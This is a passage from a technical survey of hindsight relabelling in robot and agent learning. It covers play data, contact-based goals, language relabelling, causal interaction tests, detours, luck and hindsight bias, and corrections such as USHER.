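LEO also needs a fixed list of goals and a quick test for each one. If some tests are slow, the program can skip them part of the time. Dual LEO did about as well when each update covered a random 60% of the goals. But a robot that sees its surroundings through a camera may have no such list.

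### The end of a window of human play

A camera image can itself serve as a goal. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded people operating a simulated robot arm through virtual reality. The arm stood at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. The operators did whatever they liked, and nobody divided the recording into tasks or reset the scene.

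Play-GCBC (play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioural cloning) is the simpler of the two methods that Lynch and colleagues tried on this data. It cuts a random window of about a second from the recording and treats the last frame as the goal, which is reachable because the operator reached it. It then trains a policy, without rewards or Q-values, to predict each of the operator's actions from the current observation and that goal. Seven hours of play at 30 frames a second contain about 750,000 starting points for such windows, so the recording yields many labelled examples with almost no extra work.

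People reach the same end in different ways. If a ball starts beside a cup and ends up inside it, the operator may have placed it there, tossed it or bounced it in. A policy trained on all three with the same goal receives conflicting examples. The second method, Play-LMP (latent motor plans), therefore gives the policy an extra input, a short code for the manner of the movement. One network computes the code from the full window. Another receives only the first and last frames and learns to predict which codes are likely. When the robot has to reach a new goal, no window exists yet, so the second network generates a new code about once a second.

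Lynch and colleagues also measured how many different object states play reaches. They described the objects with 11 numbers, such as the block's position and how far the drawer was open, divided the range of each into ten bins, and counted the distinct combinations that occurred. For the same recording time, play produced 4.2 times as many combinations as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks and 14.4 times as many as random movements.

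They then tested the robot on those 18 tasks, which included opening the drawer and pushing a particular button. A single Play-LMP policy succeeded in 85.5% of trials. Eighteen separate policies, each cloned from 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. Play-LMP still reached 71.8% when trained on 30 minutes of play, compared with 90 minutes of demonstrations for the cloned policies. All of these policies received the objects' true positions instead of images.

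Unlike the policies trained on demonstrations, the policies trained on play also tended to try again after a failure. In one run, the robot knocked over the block it was reaching for and then picked it up. Lynch and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the play recordings help, because an operator who drops a block and picks it up again shows how to recover. An editor of expert demonstrations would have discarded that footage. They observed the retrying in individual runs and did not measure how often it happened.

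Belkhale and Sadigh (2022) object in *PLATO* that the end of a window is often not what the person was after. Some windows end while the hand is still on its way to a block. No object has moved, so the goal is the same as the starting state and doesn't explain the movement. The hand's position can't be part of the goal, because a user who wants the block moved doesn't know where the hand should end up. Other windows run from one activity into the next. If the person pushes one block and then lifts another, the program attaches the result of the lift to the actions of the push. Changing the length of the windows reduces one problem but worsens the other, because some activities take much longer than others.

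PLATO divides the recording by contact. The approach lasts until the robot touches an object, the interaction lasts as long as the contact does, and the aftermath runs until the next contact. PLATO takes its goal from the aftermath. If the person shoves a block and it slides to a halt, any of the block's positions after contact ends can be the goal. The policy learns to reproduce the approach and the interaction given that goal, however long the approach took. Like CLIC, PLATO ties each goal to something that happened to an object.

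Belkhale and Sadigh tested the three methods on seven ways of moving a block in a two-dimensional world. When they trained on about eight hours of human play, PLATO's success rates averaged 71%, Play-LMP's 45% and Play-GCBC's 40%. With play from a script that picked actions at random, the averages were 83%, 55% and 52%. They also trained PLATO and Play-LMP in simulation and ran both on a real arm, where PLATO succeeded in 35 of 40 pushes and Play-LMP in 29. The human play was not entirely free, because the one operator had seen the test tasks and tried to give each about equal time.

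It is less clear that better goals produced these gains. PLATO's code describes only the interaction, and the network that proposes codes receives the positions of the objects but not of the robot. In one variant, Belkhale and Sadigh kept PLATO's goals but also gave this network the robot's starting position, as in Play-LMP. The average on scripted play fell from 83% to 58%, close to Play-LMP's 55%. So the choice of goals seems to have helped only when the network also had to rely on the objects' positions.

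Contact doesn't always show what an operator was trying to do. An operator may brush a cabinet door on the way to a block, and PLATO will store this as a demonstration of opening the door slightly. Belkhale and Sadigh accept such labels as valid, because the door did open slightly, but warn that frequent accidents could teach the policy bad habits. They also added false contact signals, so that up to 12% of the interactions in the training data involved no contact. Performance on most tasks fell little, if at all. The success rate for pulling a block to the right fell from 81% to 10% at the highest level of false signals, although this was a single training run and the results for pulling varied a lot.

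### Goals written in words

People usually tell a robot what to do in words, not with a puck's position or a camera frame. To relabel a trajectory in language, somebody or something must first describe what the robot did. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to write this description. Such a model takes video and text as input and produces text.

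The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The baseline training method, GRPO, has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none is above average and the policy learns nothing. For example, Xu and colleagues told a real robot arm to put a green container in a bowl. At first it never succeeded and often grasped a roll of tape instead.

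When a group's average success is below 80%, Learning from Hindsight picks one failed attempt and gives the vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes a short instruction that the robot carried out, such as "put the tape in the bowl", or answers "Nothing". In a second query, the model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unsure. All the attempts must share one instruction because GRPO compares them with each other. The policy then trains on the original and relabelled groups together.

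Relabelling an attempt with a new instruction requires a correction, because the robot chose its actions under a different one. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over a long attempt this product becomes tiny, with a median of about two in a trillion. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step. This introduces some bias, but the exact correction did worse than GRPO without any relabelling.

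On simulated tasks with familiar scenes and unfamiliar instructions, the method needed 6 training steps to match the level GRPO reached after about 30. It could use 70–80% of the groups, while GRPO had to discard most. On the real arm, success at putting the container in the bowl rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO, although each figure comes from a single training run.

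The new instruction can even be nearly the opposite of the original. In one simulated task, the robot never managed to close a microwave when trained with GRPO. Its failed attempts were relabelled with instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open" and "Put the mug inside the microwave". With these labels, it reached 60% success after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy learned about the door and the microwave from the relabelled attempts and used this to close the door.

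Labelling errors are a new risk here, because CLIC's learner reads an object's value directly and cannot get it wrong. A vision-language model prompted to describe what a robot did will usually output an action, even if the arm only twitched. The list of objects and the two options for abstaining, "Nothing" and "unsure", are meant to limit these errors, and the gains shrank when Xu and colleagues removed any of the three. The model still mislabels some attempts. When a robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, the model labelled the attempt "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl", which appears among examples that come with a warning about hallucinations. The same model also writes the instruction and evaluates the attempts, so the second query may repeat an error from the first.

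Xu and colleagues don't give an overall error rate. They did test the extreme case by shuffling the instructions between groups, and success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. The labels clearly have to match the behaviour, but this test doesn't show how much a few wrong labels would lower success.

Relabelling in words also works for agents that act only on a computer. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notes for a language-model agent based on its past attempts at office tasks and customer service. For some of the failed attempts, a language model invents a different task that the agent's actions would have solved, and the agent then tries that task from scratch. About half of the failures turn into successes this way, and the share of successes among the attempts used to write the notes rises from half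 to about two-thirds. The system draws warnings about what went wrong from the failures and recipes to follow from the successes.

With the finished notes, the agent's success rate rose from 53.3% to 61.7% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and from 44.3% to 48.5% on a spreadsheet test. These gains come from the whole system, which also searches for the best wording of each note, but Kirtania and colleagues report that relabelling helped on every test. The second try gives BREW a safeguard that the robot method lacks, since the recipe can come from an attempt the agent made after being given the new task. The second try doesn't show that the original attempt would have solved that task. It also requires an agent that can try again, and a learner with only a recording of Bob can't ask him to do so.

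## Changes the demonstrator caused and changes that merely happened

A learner that has only a recording of Bob must decide which of the recorded changes he caused. CLIC only checks whether an object's value changed. This is enough in Fournier and colleagues' grid, where nothing changes during a demonstration unless Bob touches it.

The check sometimes attributes changes to the demonstrator that he didn't cause. If a ball rolls down a slope while Bob is looking for his keys, the learner stores his search as a demonstration of moving the ball, and the margin loss then raises the value of searching. If somebody else opens a window while Bob tidies, the learner attributes that change to him too. Changes like these, which don't depend on the agent's actions, are called exogenous. The check also misses cases where the demonstrator prevents a change. When Bob holds a door shut against the wind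 by leaning on it, the door's state stays the same, so CLIC stores nothing.

### The block nobody pushed and the puck nobody hit

Agents that relabel their own attempts have a similar problem. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

In one example, a robot in a large room has to push a block to a given spot. Early in training it seldom touches the block, so hindsight relabelling usually turns the block's starting position into the goal. When the block is already at its goal, the robot does best to stay away from it. The robot therefore gets a lot of practice at avoiding the block, which is useful only in a situation it will rarely face.

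The other case is air hockey on a table where gravity pulls the puck towards the agent's end. If the agent misses, the puck drops to the bottom and the episode ends. Relabelling then turns "puck at the bottom" into the goal, which the agent reaches by missing. The real goals are all in the upper half of the table. CLIC's check would rule out the untouched block but not this puck, which was moving the whole time.

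Chuck and colleagues' remedy, Hindsight Relabelling using Interactions (HInt), keeps a relabelled attempt only if the agent affected the target object. This requires a test for whether one thing affected another.

### The same moment with one object missing

Their test rests on a null counterfactual, which is the same situation with one object absent. Object $i$ interacts with object $j$ if removing $i$ would have changed the probability of what $j$ did next:

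$$p(s'_j \mid s) \neq p(s'_j \mid s \circ s_i)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s \circ s_i$ is the same state without object $i$, and $s'_j$ is the next state of object $j$. By this definition Bob does affect the door he leans on, because without him it would probably have blown open.

A program can observe only one version of a moment, so it has to predict the other. Chuck and colleagues train a masked forward model, a neural network that takes the state, the action and a mask, and outputs a probability distribution over each object's next state. The mask sets which objects may influence the prediction for each object. The training episodes contain different sets of objects. When an episode has no red ball, the network trains on it with the red ball masked out and learns what the other objects do without it.

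To test a candidate cause, the program compares how probable the observed outcome was with the candidate and without it:

$$\log f(s'_j \mid \text{all objects}) - \log f(s'_j \mid \text{object } i \text{ masked}) > \epsilon$$

Chuck and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1. With natural logarithms, the outcome must be at least 2.7 times as probable with the candidate present.

Suppose a blue ball is rolling to the right and the program tests whether a red ball affected it. The probabilities below are made up.

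| What happened | Probability with red | Probability without red | Difference of logs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red hits blue, and blue bounces back | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.4 | interaction |
| Red passes at a distance, and blue rolls on | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.03 | none |
| The same, in a corner where the training data never show blue alone | 0.58 | 0.10 | 1.8 | interaction (wrong) |

In the last row red did nothing, but the model has no training examples of blue alone in that corner, so its prediction there is poor. To reduce such errors, Chuck and colleagues train a second network, the interaction detector, to predict the test's result from the state and action. They then train the two networks in turn. Wherever the detector predicts no interaction, the forward model trains with red masked out even though red was present. This gives it examples of how blue behaves in the corner without red's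 influence, so the 0.10 should rise towards 0.58. The detector is also faster because it evaluates all pairs of objects at once.

Many recordings contain no episodes with missing objects, so Chuck and colleagues simulated absences for their four physical test worlds. They trained a simpler model to predict each object's next state from only that object's current state. If the prediction is good, as for a ball that keeps its velocity, probably nothing acted on the object, and the program can mask out other objects at random. This method would fail for the door that Bob holds shut. A shut door that stays shut is easy to predict, so the program would sometimes mask Bob out and learn that the door stays shut without him.

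### Chains of interactions

An agent often affects an object through another one, as when a robot arm pushes a stick that pushes a block. HInt builds a graph with a node for every object at every time step and an arrow wherever the detector finds an interaction. Each object also has an arrow to itself at the next step. HInt keeps the attempt only if a path leads from the agent's actions to the target object, and it takes the new goal from the steps after the path arrives. The interactions must happen in the right order, so if the stick bumped the block at step 3 and the arm first touched the stick at step 4, no path exists and HInt rejects the attempt.

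One false arrow can complete a path that shouldn't exist. In the test worlds with obstacles, Chuck and colleagues used a simpler rule, under which the object that the agent controls most directly, such as the paddle, must itself interact with the target. This rule would reject the attempt with the stick. They also describe requiring a minimum number of interactions, because a path shows that the agent had some influence but not how much. Each object has an arrow to itself, so a puck that the agent has grazed once counts as controlled from then on, even while it falls to the bottom.

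### How well detection and filtering work

Chuck and colleagues compared their detector with four others, which use signals such as a network's gradients or attention weights to identify causes. The table gives results for the default version of each physical world. The error rates are for the better of the two network designs they tried. The training hours are for HInt with the learned detector and for ordinary hindsight relabelling.

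| Test world | Errors, null counterfactual | Errors, best rival | Training steps | Hours, HInt | Hours, ordinary relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding shapes | 4.5% | 13.7% | 50 million | 62 | 23 |
| Air hockey | 11.3% | 14.3% | 10 million | 13 | 5 |
| Robot pushing a block | 5.1% | 6.2% | 10 million | 21 | 15 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 7.2% | 19.7% | 3 million | 17 | 8 |

In an abstract world of interacting vectors, the error rate was 0.8% in the simplest version but 25.1% in the version with six vectors, where the best competing method had an error rate of 27.3%.

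Half the steps in these tests were interactions, but in many of the worlds interactions make up only 0.01% to 0.5% of ordinary steps. If interactions make up 0.5% of steps and the block-pushing detector is wrong equally often about both kinds of step, then in 1,000 steps it would correctly flag about five interactions and wrongly flag about 50 other steps. The detector seems to do better than that in practice, because agents trained with its output did as well as agents trained with the true record of contacts, and sometimes better. Chuck and colleagues suggest that the detector may ignore contacts that barely move the target.

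HInt learned at least as efficiently as the methods it was compared with in all four worlds, and needed as few as a quarter of the steps. Those methods included the same learning algorithm without relabelling, with ordinary relabelling, and with relabelling plus extra training on transitions it predicted badly. Two others used estimates of causal influence to guide exploration. One came from Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), whose *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* measures when an agent's actions can affect an object. Chuck and colleagues plotted 3,000 relabelled goals from the world of colliding shapes and found that HInt had mostly removed goals at the target's starting position, as intended.

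Training with the learned detector took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hours for the same number of steps, so learning in fewer steps does not always save time. In air hockey, none of the agents learned until they also received a denser reward based on the puck's distance from the goal.

*Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found less benefit from adding a simplified HInt to a different learning algorithm with hindsight relabelling. The algorithm did better with it on three of 11 simulated tasks, worse on six and the same on two, and most of the differences were small. This version of HInt favored moments when the robot was near the object and used no counterfactual, so the results don't test the null counterfactual. A similar preference for goals near the moment of contact helped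 a third type of algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states sampled at random. On a real air-hockey table, it raised the score from 5 of 20 goals to 12. Attention to interactions therefore seems to help some learning algorithms much more than others.

### Applying the test to Bob

All these experiments filter an agent's own attempts. The chains start from the learner's actions, which the learner always knows. To sort Bob's trajectories, a program would have to treat Bob as one of the objects and start the chains from his actions. It would also need to predict what would happen in the room without him.

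The best data for telling which changes Bob caused are recordings of the room while he is out. If Bob appears in every recording, hiding him from the model isn't enough. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict the effects of actions, explains that masking an object changes the model's input without changing what happens in the world. Suppose drawers in the recordings open only when Bob pulls them. Even with Bob masked, the model may correctly predict from the handle's movement that the drawer will open. The program would then treat the drawer as if it would have opened without Bob, and discard a good demonstration.

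Whether Bob caused a change also depends on whether the program compares what happened with a case where he is absent or one where he is idle. *Do-JEPA* makes the second comparison, between an action and a null action in the same state. Suppose Bob stands in front of an automatic door and waves as it opens. Without Bob the door would have stayed shut, so he caused it to open. If he had stood still it would have opened anyway, so his wave did not cause it to open. A learner choosing which of Bob's actions to copy needs the comparison with an idle Bob as well. Seitzer and colleagues' measure instead captures whether Bob's actions could affect an object. When he walks past a lamp within reach, the measure is high whether or not he touches the switch.

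The test can also fail when more than one person acts. Suppose Bob and Ann push a box together, and either could have moved it alone. The box still moves if the program removes only Bob or only Ann, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Chuck and colleagues' formal definition of a cause, in an appendix, allows a set of objects to be a joint cause, but their detector tests candidates one at a time.

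The program also needs a scene already divided into objects. In their one experiment with images, Chuck and colleagues took each object's outline from the simulator and added its position and velocity. The program's error rate was 13.9%, compared with 18.1% for the best rival method. In *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) train a model to find objects and their interactions from pixels, which could remove this requirement.

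A video model could instead produce the missing recording. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trained one to remove a person or object from a video together with its physical effects. The training data included about 4,500 pairs of simulated scenes with and without a human. When the model removes a person holding a balloon, the balloon floats away. In 125 comparisons on real videos, viewers preferred its result to those of six other systems 65% of the time. A learner could compare a video of Bob with an edited version without him and attribute the differences to him.

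Such edits are not yet generally reliable enough for this. In *PhyCoVE*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven other video editing models on 533 physical edits, including removals. The best model scored 0.13 on a scale from 0 (everything moves as before) to 1 (the full physical change appears). The models mostly erased the object and left its effects in place. If a model erased Bob but left the drawer opening, the learner would conclude that the drawer opens by itself. *VideoPhysEdit* (2026) instead rebuilds the filmed scene as a physics simulation, deletes an object and simulates what follows. This method is designed for rigid objects, and Bob's body is not rigid.

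### Caused but not intended

Even a perfect causal test would not reveal what Bob wanted. Suppose he reaches for a book and knocks over a vase with his elbow. Without him the vase would still be standing, and a chain of interactions leads from his movement to the vase, so the trajectory passes the test and the learner stores it as a demonstration of knocking over a vase. Conversely, suppose Bob is walking over to open a window when the wind blows it open. He got what he intended but didn't cause it, so the test correctly rejects the trajectory as a demonstration of opening windows.

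Chuck and colleagues want to keep attempts in which the agent is "responsible" for the outcome, meaning only that the agent caused it. That suits CLIC, which already ignores Bob's intentions. A causal test would remove the rolling ball from CLIC's list but leave the vase.

The test also doesn't show that the learner could repeat what Bob did, since he may have opened a lock with a key the learner lacks. And causal chains can lead to outcomes far from anything Bob intended. If he leaves a chair beside a shelf, and an hour later a child climbs on the chair and breaks a jar, a causal path runs from Bob through the chair and the child to the broken jar.

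## Detours and lucky successes: when an incidental outcome teaches the wrong lesson

Even when Bob did cause a change, he may have done so in a way that nobody should copy. If he did something else first, his route may be far longer than necessary. If he took a risk and got lucky, the same actions may usually fail. Fournier and colleagues describe CLIC's demonstrations as "not necessarily optimal", but the margin loss treats every demonstrated action as the best one available.

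### Every stop on a shortest path

Relabelling demonstrations is safest when the demonstrator always takes the shortest path. Ding, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, make this assumption explicitly. Their learner knows which goal $g$ the expert was heading for, and it also treats every later state on the expert's path as a goal:

$$(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g) \;\rightarrow\; (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g' = s_{t+k})$$

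If goals are complete states, any piece of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. An expert who takes the shortest path from the bedroom to the kitchen through the hall has therefore also demonstrated how to reach the hall. If there were a quicker way to the hall, the expert would have used it to reach the kitchen sooner.

Ding and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated tasks: moving through four connected rooms, pushing a block, lifting a block and stacking two blocks. With 20 demonstrations per task, the rule improved behavioural cloning on all four and sped up two methods that combine demonstrations with practice. In the four rooms, a policy cloned without the rule could not reach many of the places the experts had passed through. Intermediate states are therefore worth learning from, at least when the demonstrator heads directly for the goal.

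### Nine steps where two would do

The argument about pieces of shortest paths fails when a goal covers only part of the state, as CLIC's goals do. Imagine a row of cells with a radio in cell 0 and a lamp in cell 4, each switched on by one touch. Bob starts in cell 1, goes three cells right, switches on the lamp, goes four cells left and switches on the radio. This takes nine steps, and no shorter route leaves both objects on and Bob in cell 0. But a learner whose only goal is to switch on the radio can go left and touch it in two steps. CLIC's reward is −1 for every step except the last, so without discounting, Bob's route has a return of −8 and the short one −1.

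The relabelling rule stores all nine transitions as a demonstration of switching on the radio. The last five are good examples to copy, because the quickest way from the lamp to the radio is to walk left and touch it, but the first four are bad ones. In the starting cell, the true value is −1 for going left and −3 for going right, since an agent that goes right can turn round at once. If the learner had these correct values, the margin loss would be (−1 + 1) − (−3) = 3. Training would then raise the value of going right and lower the value of going left until the value of going right exceeded the other by 1.

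A learner may also pick up a false rule from the nine copies. In cell 1, Bob went right while the lamp was off and left once it was on. A learner that imitates him may switch on the lamp before the radio every time, as if the radio needed it. In CLIC's nested world, some objects do depend on others in this way, and a single trajectory can't show whether a step was necessary.

CLIC's experiments contained few detours of this kind because Bob operated only the objects his goal required. Ding and colleagues used lifting and stacking goals, which also cover only part of the state (the positions of the blocks). Their rule still helped there, presumably because the experts only moved the blocks to their targets.

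### Letting go of the demonstration

One remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of the imitation loss during training. Ding and colleagues start the weight at 0.1 and cut it by 10% after every 250 practice attempts, so it falls to 0.01 after about 5,500 attempts. The agent can then outperform the expert. However, the schedule is fixed and reduces the influence of good and bad examples at the same rate.

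They also describe a more selective method from earlier work, called a Q-filter. The learner imitates an action $a_B$ only if it currently values that action above the one its own policy $\pi$ would choose:

$$Q(s, a_B, g) > Q(s, \pi(s,g), g)$$

With correct values, the filter would drop Bob's first move to the right, because −3 is below −1. But early in training, Q-learning on Bob's transitions alone incorrectly ranks his actions below the untried ones. The filter would then reject almost everything he did, when his demonstrations would help the learner most.

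CLIC relies mainly on continued reinforcement learning. A detour does not distort the Q-learning loss, which uses the best next action instead of Bob's, so the learner only has to discover the shortcut. If the row were part of CLIC's grid and imitation had just put "right" ahead of the other four actions by the margin of 1, the learner would still go left about 15% of the time. Bob never stood in cell 0 with the lamp off, so the learner's values there might be about equal, in which case it would touch the radio about 20% of the time. Roughly 3% of its attempts would then begin with the short route, and it would probably find that route within a few dozen attempts. A shortcut that required ten exact steps would be far harder to find. Bob also performs new trajectories every 5,000 steps, so if he keeps making the detour, the margin loss keeps reinforcing it.

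Ding and colleagues tested a different kind of imperfect demonstrator, an expert that sometimes acts at random. It took a random action 40% to 50% of the time in three of the tasks, and 10% of the time in the stacking task. Adding behavioural cloning to hindsight relabelling then brought hardly any improvement over relabelling alone. Their method, goalGAIL, performed much better. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, and rewards the learner for transitions that resemble the expert's. Ding and colleagues suggest that this can reward any move in the right direction, while cloning trains the learner to copy one particular action. But if Bob walks to the lamp every time, his detour is consistent rather than random, and a discriminator will probably learn to reward it as well.

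### A gamble that always seems to pay

Luck causes a different problem, which also affects Q-learning. An agent can try to reach a goal $g$ by gambling or by taking a safe route. The gamble reaches $g$ in one step with probability 0.2; otherwise the agent lands in a ditch and the episode ends. The safe route always reaches $g$ in three steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.2 and the safe route 0.9² = 0.81.

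Suppose 20 of 100 recorded gambles reached $g$ and the other 80 ended in the ditch. If the learner relabels each gamble with the outcome it reached, it stores the 20 as successes under $g$ and the 80 as successful demonstrations of getting into the ditch. No copy under $g$ shows the gamble failing, so Q-learning assigns the gamble a value of 1 and ranks it above the safe route, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

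Hindsight experience replay reduces the error because it also stores each transition with its original goal. The table assumes that the agent was trying to reach $g$ in all 100 gambles.

| Copies the learner keeps | Successes under $g$ | Failures under $g$ | Estimated value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original goals only | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Original goals plus four relabelled copies of each | 100 | 80 | 0.56 |
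| Relabelled copies only | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the mixture, the agent correctly takes the safe route, but it would still take the gamble too readily. It would switch if the true chance of success rose above about 46%, when it should switch only above 81%.

Researchers call this error hindsight bias. Schroecker and Isbell illustrate it in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that has to walk around a cliff while random noise sometimes pushes it sideways. After a fall, relabelling replaces the goal with one the agent did reach, so the agent never learns about falls while training on the real goal. It underestimates the danger and takes a path that is too short.

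### When relabelling is biased and when it is not

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove one theorem about when hindsight relabelling goes wrong and another about when it doesn't.

For the negative result, they take any world with a finite number of states and add one action, $a^*$. It sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for good. The theorem says that if hindsight experience replay settles on values $Q_\infty$, they are too high for this action in every state where the agent is not yet frozen, and for every goal:

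$$Q_\infty(s, a^*, g) > Q^*(s, a^*, g)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the true value. The proof first shows that the learned values of frozen states are correct, so any error must come from the jump. In a world with $S$ states, the jump's true probability of reaching a given goal is $1/S$. But a frozen agent has only one state in its future, so relabelling always picks the state where it landed, and every relabelled copy shows the jump succeeding. Mixing these copies with the originals raises the apparent success rate above $1/S$. With 100 states, four relabelled copies per original, and an agent that jumps equally often whatever its goal, the apparent rate is about 80%, while the true rate is 1%.

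The positive result covers deterministic worlds, where the state and action completely determine the next state. In these worlds, hindsight experience replay is an unbiased form of Q-learning if the agent can get from any state to any other and sometimes tries every action. The proof uses the fact that only one next state is possible, so knowing that the agent later reached $g$ adds no information about the next state. Relabelling therefore changes only how often the learner trains on each combination of state, action and goal, and its target values stay correct. In a world with chance, reaching $g$ later is evidence about what happened right after the action, so the copies relabelled with $g$ are an unrepresentative sample of next states.

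This is reassuring for work with many simulated robots, but it applies only to the Q-learning loss. The margin loss still favours the detour in the row with the lamp and the radio, even though that row is fully deterministic.

Blier and Ollivier also ran experiments in a four-dimensional world with noise in every movement. When they added the jump, the agent with hindsight relabelling learned to use it every time and failed, while goal-conditioned Q-learning without relabelling learned to reach its goals. Without the jump, the agent with relabelling learned fastest despite the noise. The bias seems to do serious harm only when chance makes a bad action look better than a good one.

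### Putting the failures back

A correction has to bring failures back into the data for each goal. Blier and Ollivier's method, δ-DQN, raises the value of whichever goal the current state satisfies, and separately passes values back from the next state for a goal chosen independently of what happened. The method is unbiased, but its updates vary a lot. It never learned to push a block with a simulated arm, a task that hindsight experience replay solves easily.

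Schroecker and Isbell propose directly estimating the probability that an agent will end up at each goal after an action. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, this probability, suitably discounted, is proportional to the action's value. A model trained on all 100 gambles would estimate a 20% chance of reaching $g$, because it divides the number of successes by the total number of gambles, including the failures.

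Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, keep hindsight relabelling and reweight its samples. Their starting point is a formula for the bias. Let $f(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability that relabelling will pick $g$ as the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $f(g \mid s')$ be the same probability once the next state $s'$ is known. Every term also depends on the goal the agent was pursuing and the number of steps left, which are omitted here. Among the copies labelled $g$, the probability of each next state is

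$$p(s' \mid s,a,g) = \frac{f(g \mid s')}{f(g \mid s,a)}\; p(s' \mid s,a)$$

The fraction, called the bias ratio, is 1/0.2 = 5 after a successful gamble, so success appears five times too often and its apparent probability rises from 0.2 to 1. After a failed gamble the ratio is 0, so failures never appear. Schramm and colleagues believe an earlier correction, BHER, is wrong because it assumes that the goal gives no information about the next state.

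No weight can restore failures that are missing from the data. USHER therefore draws a share $\alpha$ of the new goals at random from all possible goals, regardless of the outcome, and weights each copy by

$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, 60% of the gambles stored under $g$ succeed and 40% fail. Weighting each success by 1/3 and each failure by 2 recovers the true probabilities, 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. In practice, USHER uses a much smaller $\alpha$ for its Q-values, so a rare failure could get a very large weight and destabilise learning. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights. They got the best results with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3, which leave some of the bias in place.

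USHER also separates the policy goal, which the agent was pursuing, from the reward goal, which is used to score the result. Other methods merge the two. USHER's value network takes both as inputs because the chance of ending up at $g$ depends on what the agent does next, which depends on its policy goal. The separation also removes some bias by itself. In a continuous space, an agent almost never hits its exact policy goal by chance, so nearly all copies in which the two goals are identical come from transitions that kept their original goal. These include failures in the right proportion. The network can still pick up bias from copies with similar goals, which the weights are meant to correct.

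In a simulated driving task, the agent trained with ordinary hindsight relabelling ran a red light, and the one trained with USHER waited. In another task, a mobile robot threw a ball at a target with a 50% chance of wind, and USHER raised its success rate from 55% to 75%. A wheeled robot had to choose between a short path that was sometimes blocked and a longer way round. In simulation, it succeeded close to 100% of the time with USHER and about 50% without. The physical robot succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials with USHER and 4 out of 10 without, too few trials to show a difference. USHER matched ordinary relabelling on three deterministic arm tasks but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

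### Imitating successes without estimating values

Many programs do without Q-values. They label each trajectory with an outcome it reached and clone the actions given that label, as Play-GCBC does with windows of human play. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, use Bayes' rule to work out what such a policy learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto p(g \mid s,a)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

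Here $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted chance of reaching $g$ later, and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, whatever the agent was trying to do. The policy therefore favors actions that are common in the data as well as actions that lead to $g$. If a demonstrator gambles nine times out of ten, gambling gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the safe route gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, ignoring the discount. The cloned policy gambles 64% of the time and reaches $g$ in only 49% of attempts, although the safe route never fails.

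Eysenbach and colleagues describe cloning as two steps, which first average the behaviour for all goals and then reweight that average by how well each action serves the given goal. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can hurt if different goals call for different actions in the same state. In a simple one-state problem, the cloned policies scored about 13% lower than the policies that produced the data. In a small navigation task where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other, repeated cloning never found a near-optimal route to the rarer goal.

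Their correction trains a second policy without goals, so that policy learns $\beta$. Dividing the first policy by the second cancels the habits. For the gambler, this gives 0.64/0.9 against 0.36/0.1, or about 1 to 5, which is the true ratio of the success rates. The program then multiplies the result by the policy the agent was following for that goal. The median improvement was 3% on a set of standard tasks, but 149% when the data consisted mostly of poor actions and 62% when the experimenters restricted the range of goals. Standard tests may therefore make simple cloning look safer than it is.

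One could also be stricter about which outcomes count as successes. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a row of cells where the agent had to learn to go far left or far right. They compared labelling almost every cell as a success for one of the directions with labelling only the outermost cells. The strict labels gave better policies when data were plentiful but worse ones when data were scarce, because the program threw away most attempts.

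In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) study programs that imitate attempts with a high total reward. In their gambling task, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but its average payoff is −2.5. When the data contain every action equally often, a third of the attempts that earned 1 came from this gamble. A program told to earn 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They prove that this kind of imitation can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no information about how the world responded to the agent's actions. Deterministic worlds satisfy essentially the same condition in Blier and Ollivier's proof.

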